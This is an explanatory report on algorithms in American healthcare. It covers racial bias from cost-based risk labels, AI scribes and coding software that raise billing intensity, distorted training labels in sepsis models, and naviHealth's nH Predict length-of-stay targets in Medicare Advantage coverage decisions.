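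The programme could have selected patients better without changing the score. When the researchers kept the enrolment rate at each score level but picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, 26.9% of those selected were Black, and everyone selected together accounted for 6.4% of all active conditions.

The study doesn't establish why the review added so little. Besides doctors' decisions, enrolment depended on where a patient's practice was, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. Some doctors may also have chosen patients who seemed likely to cooperate or who had nobody to help them at home, and counts of chronic conditions wouldn't reflect those reasons.

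The design of the review probably mattered too. A doctor looking at one patient's file cannot see that White patients with the same score tend to have one fewer condition, because that pattern is visible only across thousands of patients. Doctors also received referrals based on the score, so a patient below the 55th percentile depended on someone noticing their need without that prompt.

### Can a count of diagnoses stand in for need?

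The study measured health mainly by counting recorded conditions, but that count, like cost, depends partly on access to care. It also depends on coding habits.

If Black patients' illnesses were more likely to go unrecorded, the true gap in health would be larger than 26.3%. Some of the data support this possibility, because Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), and many chronic conditions are first found at routine appointments. But Black patients also had nearly twice as many emergency visits and more hospital stays, where illnesses are also diagnosed. The visit counts therefore don't show whether the 26.3% figure is too low or too high.

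Blood tests and blood pressure readings are better evidence, since no coder or billing department affects the result. But somebody has to order the test, and if patients with poor access to care get tested only once they are visibly ill, the average among those tested will exaggerate how sick the whole group is. Still, only a lot of selective testing could produce gaps in the same direction for blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia at once, so the conclusion that Black patients were sicker at the same score seems secure.

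The exact figures, 26.3% and 46.5%, are less certain because both count a mild condition the same as a disabling one and depend on complete records.

The objection is stronger when the count is used as a training label, because a model trained on recorded flare-ups will reproduce differences in access and coding. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise way to measure health. Their experiment supports the claim that the count of chronic conditions was a less biased label than total cost at this hospital, but not the stronger claim that the count measures need.

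### An error, or what the buyer wanted?

Optum maintained that the algorithm worked. According to Star Tribune, UnitedHealth Group responded that the study had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do." In Massive Science's *Is artificial intelligence worsening COVID-19's toll on Black Americans?*, a company spokesperson later blamed "one health system's incorrect use" of the tool and said its recommended use was to model future costs, not to help doctors make care decisions.

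This is partly right. The white paper lists pricing among the uses of Optum's cost models. A cost label is the right one for that use, because an insurer setting premiums needs to know what its members will cost, not how ill they are.

But Optum also sold the product for choosing patients. Its undated product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, advertised help in finding "individuals who will benefit most from population health management programs." Obermeyer agreed that the score was an unbiased prediction of cost, but rejected the idea that one hospital had misused it. He told the reporter that everyone knew it predicted cost and "everyone was very obviously using it to predict risk." He thought developers, hospitals, insurers and researchers had all made the same mistake.

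The researchers' accounts differ in emphasis. The 2019 article describes the choice of cost as reasonable and the bias as something that can arise inadvertently. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for 70 Million People* (2019), an extended abstract on the same research published nine months earlier, was more direct about financial motives. It traced the choice of cost to the difference between what private organizations want and what society wants, and presented the bias as a side effect of health systems focusing on dollars rather than health. On that view, the algorithm did what its buyers wanted, to the detriment of patients.

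The buyers had a financial motive. Hospitals had started using such tools to cope with new contracts that made them responsible for the cost of care, according to the study's supplementary materials, as reported by the Star Tribune. The contracts were meant to "align the incentives of hospitals with the incentives of society." One aim of the care management programme was to reduce spending, and the most expensive patients plausibly offer the largest savings.

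The label experiment allows a rough test of this explanation. The evidence that the researchers cite suggests that care management prevents some emergencies and hospital stays but increases spending on primary care and home health assistance. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have preferred the avoidable cost label, which captured 21.5% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for the total cost label. Switching to it would have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, closing a little over half of the gap between the total cost and chronic conditions labels. To that extent, the total cost label was a mistake even from the buyer's point of view.

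The rest looks more like a conflict of interest. Predicting chronic conditions instead of avoidable cost raises the Black share of the group from 21.0% to 26.7%, but lowers the share of avoidable costs that the group accounts for from 21.5% to 18.2%. A hospital under a risk-based contract therefore has a reason to choose avoidable cost, even though predicting chronic conditions would reach sicker people. The split between error and conflict of interest is only approximate, because these figures come from one hospital and neither label measures how much the programme would change a patient's future.

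Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, treat this distinction as the starting point for regulation. In their model, the algorithm's designer pursues a private objective, while the policymaker pursues the welfare of society. When these objectives differ, telling the designer about a bad label may not be enough to get it changed.

### What the manufacturer did next

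The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

The two sides then replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some of that improvement was to be expected, since the new index included health and the test counted chronic conditions. Still, the result suggests that the company could have removed most of the measured disparity without collecting new kinds of data or abandoning cost altogether.

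At the time, the researchers described an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and hoped the improvements would reach a future version of the product. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the algorithm wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. Senator Ron Wyden's office reported in *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms* that two senators wrote to five large health companies, including UnitedHealth, and to two federal agencies.

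It is unclear whether the combined label ever reached customers. Optum's 2022 white paper doesn't mention an index of health and cost. It describes three types of model, which predict cost, hospital admission and avoidable emergency visits, so customers can get a model that predicts something other than cost, but only if they choose one. The paper still recommends the models as one way to help find candidates for care management. It also describes an internal board that reviews models for unintended consequences, including effects on health equity.

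### Do programmes still use cost labels?

A 2020 investigation by Casey Ross for the health news outlet STAT found at least half a dozen widely used products besides Optum's that predicted costs in a similar way. In one case, the software gave a White patient a score four times as high as that of a Black patient with very similar health problems. None of the developers of the most widely used systems warned customers about racial disparities. Some products may not have this problem. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare patients and found no indication of racial bias under the definition it used, although it had an obvious interest in that result.

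More than four years after the study, Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he said that many developers still described cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs." He also said the problem extends beyond race to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, who also tend to get less care than they need.

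There is less direct evidence for 2025 and 2026, but the commercial case for care management still rests on savings. IBM's *Revolutionizing total cost of care* (2025) promotes predictive analytics to insurers as a way to increase profit and lower medical spending by up to 3%. A payer with that goal could train an algorithm to predict cost, but it could also train one to predict hospital admissions.

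Maryland has chosen the second approach. *Risk Score Specifications and Codebook for The Hilltop Institute's Pre- Models* (Goetschius, Barefoot and colleagues, 2026) documents the scores that the state was using in January 2026 for about 2.1 million people in Medicare and Medicaid. The main model predicts each patient's chance of an avoidable hospital event, and care teams use it to rank the patients on their lists. Maryland also wants to reduce spending, under an agreement with the federal government, and its example shows that a payer with that goal doesn't have to predict cost.

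The Maryland label still depends on who reaches a hospital and what the hospital records. But in the 2019 data, Black patients had more emergency visits and hospital stays than White patients, so a label built from such events would probably rank Black patients higher than total cost does. A good ranking doesn't guarantee that the programme helps. Goetschius and colleagues cite research in which care coordination for high-risk patients reduced avoidable hospital stays in Medicaid but not in Medicare.

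## What do AI scribes and coding tools do to diagnoses, bills and training data?

Payers seldom see a patient's care directly. They pay according to codes that summarize the record, and two kinds of AI now help produce those codes. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Coding software reads the note along with test results and older records, and proposes diagnoses and services to bill. Both can save clinicians and coders work, but they can also raise the payment for care that would have happened anyway. The codes stay in the databases that developers use to train other medical models.

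### From a visit to a payment

Suppose a man sees his doctor about high blood pressure. The doctor renews his prescription, then asks about his diabetes, checks his last blood sugar result and leaves that treatment as it is. The visit becomes a payment in four steps:

1. The doctor or the scribe writes the note. A hurried doctor might mention only the blood pressure, while a scribe will probably include the diabetes too.
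2. The doctor, a coder or coding software turns the note into diagnosis codes and a visit code. American visit codes for established patients have five levels, and since 2021 the level has depended on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent. One stable chronic illness and a prescription generally support level 3, and two such illnesses support level 4.
3. The clinic sends the insurer a claim with these codes, usually without the note.
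4. The insurer's software checks the claim, and the insurer pays it, reduces it or refuses it.

The man received the same care whichever note went into the record, and the fuller note is more accurate. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* gives $10 to $40 as an example of the difference in payment between neighbouring levels. This is small for one visit, but a large health system bills for millions of visits.

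### One blood test on a hospital claim

Secondary diagnoses, meaning conditions other than the main reason for a hospital stay, can be worth far more. Many diagnosis-related groups come in tiers, with a higher payment if the patient also has a complication or another significant illness, and a higher one still if it is a major one. The payment is roughly:

payment = hospital's base rate × weight of the group

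In an invented example, a patient has bowel surgery at a hospital with a base rate of $10,000. The hospital is paid that rate multiplied by a weight, which is 1.7 without a complication and 2.5 with one. After the operation, the patient's haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, falls from 13.1 to 9.8 grams per decilitre. The surgeon repeats the test the next morning, sees that the level is steady and sends the patient home without treating the drop. The notes don't mention anaemia, so the hospital would receive $17,000.

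Coding software finds the haemoglobin result of 9.8 and suggests acute anaemia from blood loss. Under American rules, a coder can't bill for an abnormal result alone, so the software drafts a question to the surgeon, who agrees that the patient had the condition. The coder adds the diagnosis, which moves the stay up a payment tier, and the hospital receives $25,000, which is $8,000 (47%) more than it would have received without the diagnosis.

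It is hard to say whether the code is right. The blood loss and the surgeon's repeat check of the level support it. But intravenous fluids dilute the blood too, and the surgeon might have ordered the second test after any operation like this. The coding rules rely on the clinician's stated diagnosis rather than a fixed laboratory cut-off, so a code can comply with the rules and still fail an auditor's clinical criteria.

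Because of the tiers, the first complication on this claim adds $8,000, but a second one of the same severity adds nothing. A hospital therefore gains most by using the software to search the records of patients who don't yet have a qualifying diagnosis.

Software that looks only for missing diagnoses can inflate the total even when every suggestion it makes is correct. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have anaemia, and coders have recorded it for 25 of them and, by mistake, for 5 others, so the total of 30 happens to be right. The software finds the 5 patients the coders missed and raises the total to 35. If it also looked for unsupported codes, it would bring the total back to 30, but the hospital would earn less.

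Vendors advertise the added revenue. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) lists one company that promises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent. In its published case studies, the company credits its software with $5.3 million a year in new revenue at one health system and $11.3 million at another.

### What the Blue Cross insurers found

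Wennberg and colleagues wrote their analysis for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American insurers that would gain from lower hospital payments. They took the insurers' claims for hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025, kept only the diagnosis groups that come in tiers, and measured the share of stays in a higher tier. To estimate the cost, they compared actual spending with what the insurers would have spent if that share hadn't changed.

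The share rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. The fast-growing hospitals started lower, so some of their increase may have been catching up. They needed 8.6 points to reach the other hospitals' final level, but they rose 13 points and ended 4.4 points above it.

The claims don't record which hospitals used AI, so Wennberg and colleagues infer its role from the timing of the increase, its concentration in certain hospitals and diagnoses, and vendors' announcements. The timing fits only partly, because they describe 2022 and 2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption, but by the last quarter of 2023 the fast-growing hospitals had already reached 54.2%, more than half of their eventual increase. Something other than AI probably started the rise, although AI may have kept it going.

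The most specific evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth. In hospitals where this diagnosis grew by more than 30%, the share of maternity stays with the code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. In the other hospitals, the share with the code rose from 7.9% to 8.2% and the share with a transfusion stayed at 1.1%. Again, about half of the first group's increase in coding brought it level with the other hospitals.

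Transfusion rates are an imperfect test of whether the added codes reflect real anaemia. The rate in the first group rose by half, which is more than the brief's word "flat" suggests, but use of the anaemia code tripled. Doctors also treat milder anaemia with iron, and a claim for a fixed payment may not show that treatment. The added codes could therefore represent real but mild anaemia, and the dispute would then be over whether mild anaemia deserves a higher payment.

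One Blue Cross insurer checked patients' charts at one of the largest outliers, a hospital system where the share of maternity stays with the anaemia code had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. The audit, done with the insurer's own obstetrician, found that fewer than 20% of cases met established clinical criteria. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of all maternity stays had both the code and anaemia that met the criteria. That could still be more than the 2.9% coded in 2022, so the hospitals may have found some cases they used to miss, along with many more that didn't qualify. This is the brief's strongest evidence of unsupported coding, but it comes from one outlier and an auditor with a stake in the result.

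The association released a larger estimate in September 2026, which Niasse (2026) reported for Reuters in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*. The association found that more intense coding of hospital stays added $942 million to its members' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, or about 70%. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, coding of partial intestinal blockages rose 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and coding of excess acid in the body rose 33%. Anaemia diagnoses also increased, but transfusions did not.

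Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the association's explanation that such diagnoses "may be derived from single laboratory values," which makes them easy for AI to detect. Luke Chalker, the association's head of data science, accepted that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity" but said the findings suggested AI was playing a role. The $942 million is therefore an estimate of the cost of more intense coding, and AI caused an unknown part of it.

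An earlier estimate sounds much larger because it includes outpatient care. The hospital finance association HFMA (2026) put it at $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care between the second quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2025. This estimate can't be added to the later one because their periods overlap. Some smaller figures are also uncertain. Wennberg and colleagues attribute $22 million in maternity costs to the anaemia code over their whole study period, but Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* gives the same amount for a single year.

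Coding intensity was rising long before these tools spread. Wennberg and colleagues cite a study in *JAMA Network Open* which found that between 2012 and 2016 hospitals billed for more complications and received higher payments without a matching rise in disease severity. Trilliant cites an estimate that the growth in inpatient upcoding was worth $14.6 billion in 2019. Human coders produced those increases, so hospitals don't need AI to respond to the payment rules, but software lets them search every chart at little extra cost.

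### What scribes add to clinic bills

The most quoted figure for scribes comes from the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers, investors and federal agencies. After one health system introduced a scribe in its clinics and emergency departments, level 5 visits by established patients rose 5% and level 4 visits rose 7%. Revenue rose an average of $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. If each step up a level is worth $10 to $40, that equals about 25 to 100 visits per provider per month billed one level higher.

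The institute took this figure from a KLAS Research report that validated customers' returns from Suki, which sells a scribe. Suki has reason to publicize its most successful customers, and the institute gives no comparison with clinicians who didn't use the software. The result shows that a scribe can pay for itself through higher billing at one health system, but it is a poor guide to the average return.

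The same report estimates that scribes save each physician about two hours per year. Hospitals may still buy them to help their staff. Trilliant cites a study of 263 clinicians in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The peer-reviewed research on scribes that the two organizations cite covers adoption, time and burnout. Trilliant called the relationship between scribes and visit coding underexplored.

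Trilliant examined billing in six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. This is weak evidence about the effect of scribes because the analysis has no comparison group, the rules for visit levels changed in 2021, and most of the growth in scribe use came near the end of the period. In physicians' offices generally, level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023.

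Claims from the period of wide adoption may provide better evidence once they are available. In April 2026, the institute's director told Axios that insurers and providers in the working group agreed that coding intensity had increased, especially in 2025. She said there was not yet good data for that year, but she expected a steep rise.

### Sicker patients, better records or inflated codes?

Hospitals mainly reply that their patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital, which leaves more complex cases behind. It also notes changes in coding rules, and says that hospitals audit their codes and are legally required to code accurately.

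As evidence, the association reports that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But hospitals calculate this index from the same diagnosis-related groups that are in dispute, so it would rise if patients became sicker or if coders recorded more about the same patients.

A better argument is that simpler cases have moved out of hospital. If a hospital treats 40 complex and 60 simple cases, and 20 of the simple ones move to a day clinic, the complex share rises from 40% to 50% with no change in anyone's health or codes. This could explain part of the general increase that Wennberg and colleagues found, but it doesn't explain the anaemia results well, since nearly all American births still take place in hospital.

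*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies that make the tools say their software corrects years of under-documentation, and that they blame the billing system for the higher costs. Trilliant also thinks incomplete earlier coding is a likelier explanation than fraud. It argues that coding software follows fixed rules, that doctors may have billed too little because their notes lacked detail or because they feared prosecution, and that fraud would require some form of conspiracy across unrelated health systems.

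The first part of this argument is plausible, and the man with diabetes is an example. The point about conspiracy is weaker, because six health systems that face the same payment rules and buy similar products could all start to overbill without consulting each other. Following the rules also doesn't determine which diagnoses the software searches for.

The economist Christopher Whaley takes a position between the two sides. In a CNBC interview quoted in Bot Mutiny, he said that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate and weren't captured before, while others "clinically just don't really matter" but still raise the payment. If he is right, a hospital can bill more accurately while the payer gets less for its money.

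Claims data can distinguish some of these explanations from each other, but not the two that matter most here.

| Explanation | What claims would show | What else would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients became sicker | More diagnoses and more treatment | Worse laboratory results |
| Simple cases left the hospital | Fewer stays, with a larger share complex | Where those patients now go |
| Earlier records missed real illness | More diagnoses, little change in treatment | Charts in which the new diagnoses meet clinical criteria |
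| Codes now overstate illness | More diagnoses, little change in treatment | Charts in which the new diagnoses fail the criteria |

The last two rows look identical in claims data. Even a chart review will mislead if it covers only patients who have the code, because it leaves out the illnesses that coders missed. To attribute a change to AI, a researcher would also need to know when each hospital or clinician began using it.

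Research on sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, shows how much clinical records can add to billing data. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals Using Clinical vs Claims Data* (Rhee and colleagues, 2017) used records from 409 hospitals from 2009 to 2014. Sepsis became about 10% more common each year according to billing codes, but the researchers found no significant change when they looked for signs of infection and organ failure in the clinical data.

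### How insurers respond, and who pays

Some insurers now use their own software to pay claims at a lower level than billed, a practice called downcoding. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, their methods include flagging high-level visits that look inconsistent with the documentation and comparing a doctor's billing with that of peers with similar patients. The American Hospital Association says some programmes reduce payments automatically, without anyone reviewing the medical record, and that insurers often reverse the reduction on appeal.

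Insurers have the advantage when the reduction is small. Reworking a denied claim costs a practice $25 on average. If an appeal costs about the same, a practice that appeals a $20 downcode loses money even when it is certain to win. With an even chance of winning, an appeal makes sense only if more than $50 is at stake. Practices would therefore leave many wrong reductions unchallenged. Software that drafts appeals cheaply makes smaller reductions worth appealing, which gives providers a reason to buy another tool.

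Chalker told CNBC that at Blue Cross companies a qualified clinician always reviews "any clinical denial." It isn't clear whether this covers an automatic reduction from level 4 to level 3, in which the insurer accepts that the visit was necessary and disputes only its complexity.

Broad payment cuts can also hurt providers whose revenue never rose. Suppose one clinic's revenue rises 8% after it buys a scribe, while a clinic without one sees no change. If an insurer then cuts both clinics' payments by 5%, the first is still about 2.6% ahead of where it started, and the second is 5% behind. The institute warns of this effect and notes that hospitals without such AI tools tend to be smaller, rural or independent. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn downcoding policies after doctors and state regulators objected.

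Patients pay part of the cost directly. If the bowel surgery patient owes 20% of the hospital's payment, the added diagnosis raises that share by $1,600, unless the patient has reached the plan's yearly limit. Everyone else with the same insurer pays through premiums. In a survey by the consultancy PwC, nearly 70% of health plans ranked providers' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three forces raising costs for the coming year (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Insurers have an interest in saying so, but the head of the federal agency that runs Medicare also expects costs to rise at first, saying AI would "turbocharge" medical billing before it brought savings (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

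### The same codes inside Medicare Advantage

An insurer's view of a diagnosis code depends on who pays for it. The insurer may have to pay more when a hospital adds a code to a commercially insured patient's claim, but the government may pay the insurer more when a doctor adds one to a Medicare Advantage member's record. The American Hospital Association accuses insurers of wanting sicker members when they collect money and healthier ones when they pay it out.

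The government has acted against insurers over such codes. In a series of audits, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examines diagnoses at high risk of miscoding. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026) covers codes from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama. Trilliant notes that Kaiser Permanente, which runs both hospitals and a health plan, agreed to pay $556 million to resolve federal allegations of fraudulent coding.

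MedPAC's estimate of what coding intensity costs Medicare fell from the $40 billion it reported in 2025 to $22 billion for 2026. Medicare has finished phasing in a new payment formula that ignores many codes the old one rewarded. The same record can therefore produce a lower payment, so the estimate could have fallen even if plans record as many diagnoses as before. Researchers who use risk scores to track members' health over these years would have to adjust for both the coding and the formula.

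### When inflated codes become training data

When coders start to use a code more freely, a model trained on earlier records overestimates risk, as in the example of the clinic with a new contract. In the Blue Cross figures, the hospitals with rapid growth had one transfusion for every five anaemia codes in 2022 and one for every ten in early 2025. A model trained on the 2022 records to predict which mothers need blood would probably have been out of date within three years.

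Pooling data from different hospitals creates a different problem. If large urban hospitals use coding software and small rural ones don't, urban patients will have longer lists of diagnoses than equally ill rural patients. A model that counts recorded conditions would then direct more help to the urban patients. Developers who follow Obermeyer and colleagues in predicting chronic conditions instead of cost therefore need to check how each hospital produced its codes.

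Fuller notes can also improve training data. If a scribe records diabetes that a doctor forgot to write down, a model trained on that note learns from a more accurate record of the patient. However, this benefits only people who get an appointment.

Coding software can also reinforce its own tendencies. If developers train it on past claims, the labels are the codes that hospitals billed, or perhaps the codes that insurers agreed to pay, rather than the patients' actual conditions. The suggestions that hospitals accept then become labels for the next version, so an unsupported diagnosis that nobody challenged counts as correct.

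Payment can distort even a physical measurement. Germany has paid hospitals by diagnosis-related group since 2003, and the payment for a newborn jumps when birth weight falls below certain thresholds. *First Do No Harm. Then Do Not Cheat* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2013) compared recorded birth weights before and after the change and estimated that hospitals had moved at least 12,000 premature babies into lower weight classes, which brought in more than €100 million. The study looked at records kept by people without AI, but a model trained on those records would learn from the distorted weights, and a developer would normally treat birth weight as one of the most reliable numbers in a baby's record.

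### Sepsis models and labels made by doctors

Hospitals want early warning of sepsis because prompt antibiotics can save lives. To train a warning system, developers need to know which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Coders assign billing codes after the patient leaves. These codes are an unreliable guide to who had sepsis, as Rhee and colleagues found, and they don't show when it began. Developers can use the time doctors started treatment instead, but a model trained on that label learns to predict what doctors will do.

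The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Its first version defined sepsis by billing codes and the timing of treatment, and its inputs included doctors' orders. An order for antibiotics is a strong sign of sepsis because it means a doctor already suspects an infection. The model could therefore score well in testing by flagging cases staff had already found.

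*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a definition of sepsis that didn't depend on billing codes alone. When comparing a patient who developed sepsis with one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it.

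A different threshold would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the 63%, which doesn't depend on any threshold. Differences between hospitals, as well as the label, probably contributed to the poor result.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), tested the role of treatment more directly. It scored the Epic model using only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. The model's performance fell to about chance. Much of its apparent skill had come from information the doctors supplied, so it was least helpful before they suspected sepsis, when a warning would have been most useful.

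Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022, so the Michigan results describe the older version. The company moved its definition of when sepsis begins closer to the usual clinical standard, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training should help with differences between patient populations, but where the label still uses billing codes, it will also fit the model to the hospital's coding habits.

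### Records of what somebody paid for

The amount of treatment in a patient's record depends partly on coverage, as does the length of a nursing-facility stay. The Peterson Health Technology Institute gives the example of a provider who requests 18 sessions of physical therapy when the insurer's guideline supports 12. If the insurer approves only 12 and the patient can't pay for more, the record shows 12 sessions. A model trained on thousands of such records to estimate how much therapy patients need would predict about 12 sessions, whether or not the other six would have helped. An insurer that used this prediction to review new requests would be checking them against its own past decisions.

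Generous payment causes the opposite error, as with the radiologists whose clinic profited from follow-up scans. To correct either error, a developer would need to know how well patients recovered after shorter and longer courses of treatment, and which patients stopped because their coverage ran out.

Downcoding affects spending data in a similar way. Two patients may have identical visits, both billed at level 4, but an insurer's payment software may reduce one of the payments to level 3. In a dataset of payments, the patient with the lower payment appears cheaper to treat, and a model that uses cost to measure illness will rate them as healthier.

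## How does an insurer's prediction become a limit on care?

A prediction of how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility can become a decision about payment if an insurer plans its reviews around the predicted date and judges its staff by how closely real stays match it. The best-documented example is nH Predict, a tool made by naviHealth, a company that manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as the trade publisher Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

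### What nH Predict estimates

Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the tool in a series for STAT. A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnoses, age and living situation, and answers questions about daily functioning, such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million past patients and estimates the new patient's length of stay, discharge date and required hours of therapy.

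The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, which had hired naviHealth, stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes show she still couldn't dress herself or use the toilet without help. More than a year later, a judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

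An estimate like 16.6 days summarizes a group of people whose recoveries may have varied widely. Suppose 100 past patients match a new patient on every input, and we know how many days of care each needed. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Days needed | Patients | Total days unpaid if payment ends after day 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 |
| 19 | 15 | 30 |
| 25 | 15 | 120 |
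| 35 | 12 | 216 |
| 60 | 8 | 344 |

The median is 17 days, halfway between 15 and 19. If payment stops then, 50 of the 100 patients lose care they need, for a total of 710 days, and the 8 slowest to recover lose almost half of those days. The mean is higher, at 22.1 days, because a few stays are very long, but 35 patients still need longer than that. A model could estimate either average perfectly and still predict poorly when a particular patient should go home. More detailed inputs would narrow the range of likely stays, though some setbacks happen only after the patient arrives.

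Ross and Herman describe the tool's estimate as based on an average. They found no published study by naviHealth of how well it performs.

Real databases also record how long patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. As Obermeyer told Ross and Herman, "length of stay is not some biological variable." NaviHealth said its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so past coverage cut-offs that shortened their stays have probably shortened some of its predictions too.

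### From an estimate to a staff target

Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that naviHealth wanted its case managers to mention the tentative discharge date on their first visit and raise it again 24 to 48 hours before a denial. If a nurse objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave, the suggested reply was that the projection already accounted for severity, followed by "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the guidance was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

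The documents also contain numerical targets. In 2022, case managers were to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 within 1%. The target applied to a group of patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten people, the 2023 target allowed them a total of 101.

Whether such a target forces people out early depends partly on which average the tool uses. If it predicts the mean, its projections for the 100 invented patients total 2,210 days, exactly what they need. Short stays offset long ones, so everyone can get the care they need. If it predicts the median, the total is only 1,700 days. The 1% allowance adds 17, which leaves the patients 493 days short.

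Even with the mean, a single case manager has too few patients for the differences between them to cancel out reliably. One case manager had 27 patients at a time. If their needs varied as much as in the example, their total would typically differ from the projection by about 12% by chance. Over a year, with about 450 patients, the difference would typically be about 3%. A 1% target is therefore unreasonable for one employee, though it might be achievable across a whole company.

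A naviHealth spokesperson said the target used company-wide data, was one of several measures, and was not applied to any individual patient's care. But the 1% figure also appears in a document listing one case manager's goals. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and goals that included length of stay.

Case managers could ask for more time, but a physician reviewer made the final decision. In 2021, employees complained internally that reviewers had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager told STAT that the company didn't know of these complaints and that it trains reviewers to read the whole file.

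UnitedHealth said naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor encouraged employees to do so. The documents show that the targets and the scripted replies existed. The evidence that they changed decisions comes mainly from individual cases and a few former employees, most of them anonymous. Some of those employees found the tool useful and objected only to how managers applied it. None of this evidence shows how many patients lost coverage too soon.

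### What the Senate investigation found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, covers prior authorization for post-acute care, meaning care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation hospital or long-term hospital after an ordinary hospital stay. The staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers.

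| Insurer | What changed | Post-acute denial rate compared with the insurer's overall rate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | Denied 10.9% of post-acute requests in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022 | About 3 times as high |
| CVS | Denial rate fairly stable from 2019 to 2022, but the number of requests it reviewed rose 57.5% while enrolment rose about 40% | About 3 times as high |
| Humana | Denial rate for long-term hospitals rose 54% from 2020 to 2022 | More than 16 times as high |

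UnitedHealthcare's denial rate doubled while the company was automating parts of its review. In early 2021, it tested a model that made reviews faster and increased denials. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, the extra denials were due to evidence against approval that the first reviewers had missed. If so, the model may have corrected mistakes, but only a check of the patients' files could show whether it did.

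The report contains less about nH Predict. A January 2022 presentation describes a care coordinator using it to choose the "optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital, so the tool had some role before the patient was placed. But the denial rates don't separate cases that involved nH Predict from those that didn't. The subcommittee called the data troubling regardless of whether the denials came from predictive technology or human discretion. It said its evidence didn't show how far Humana used such technology to deny requests.

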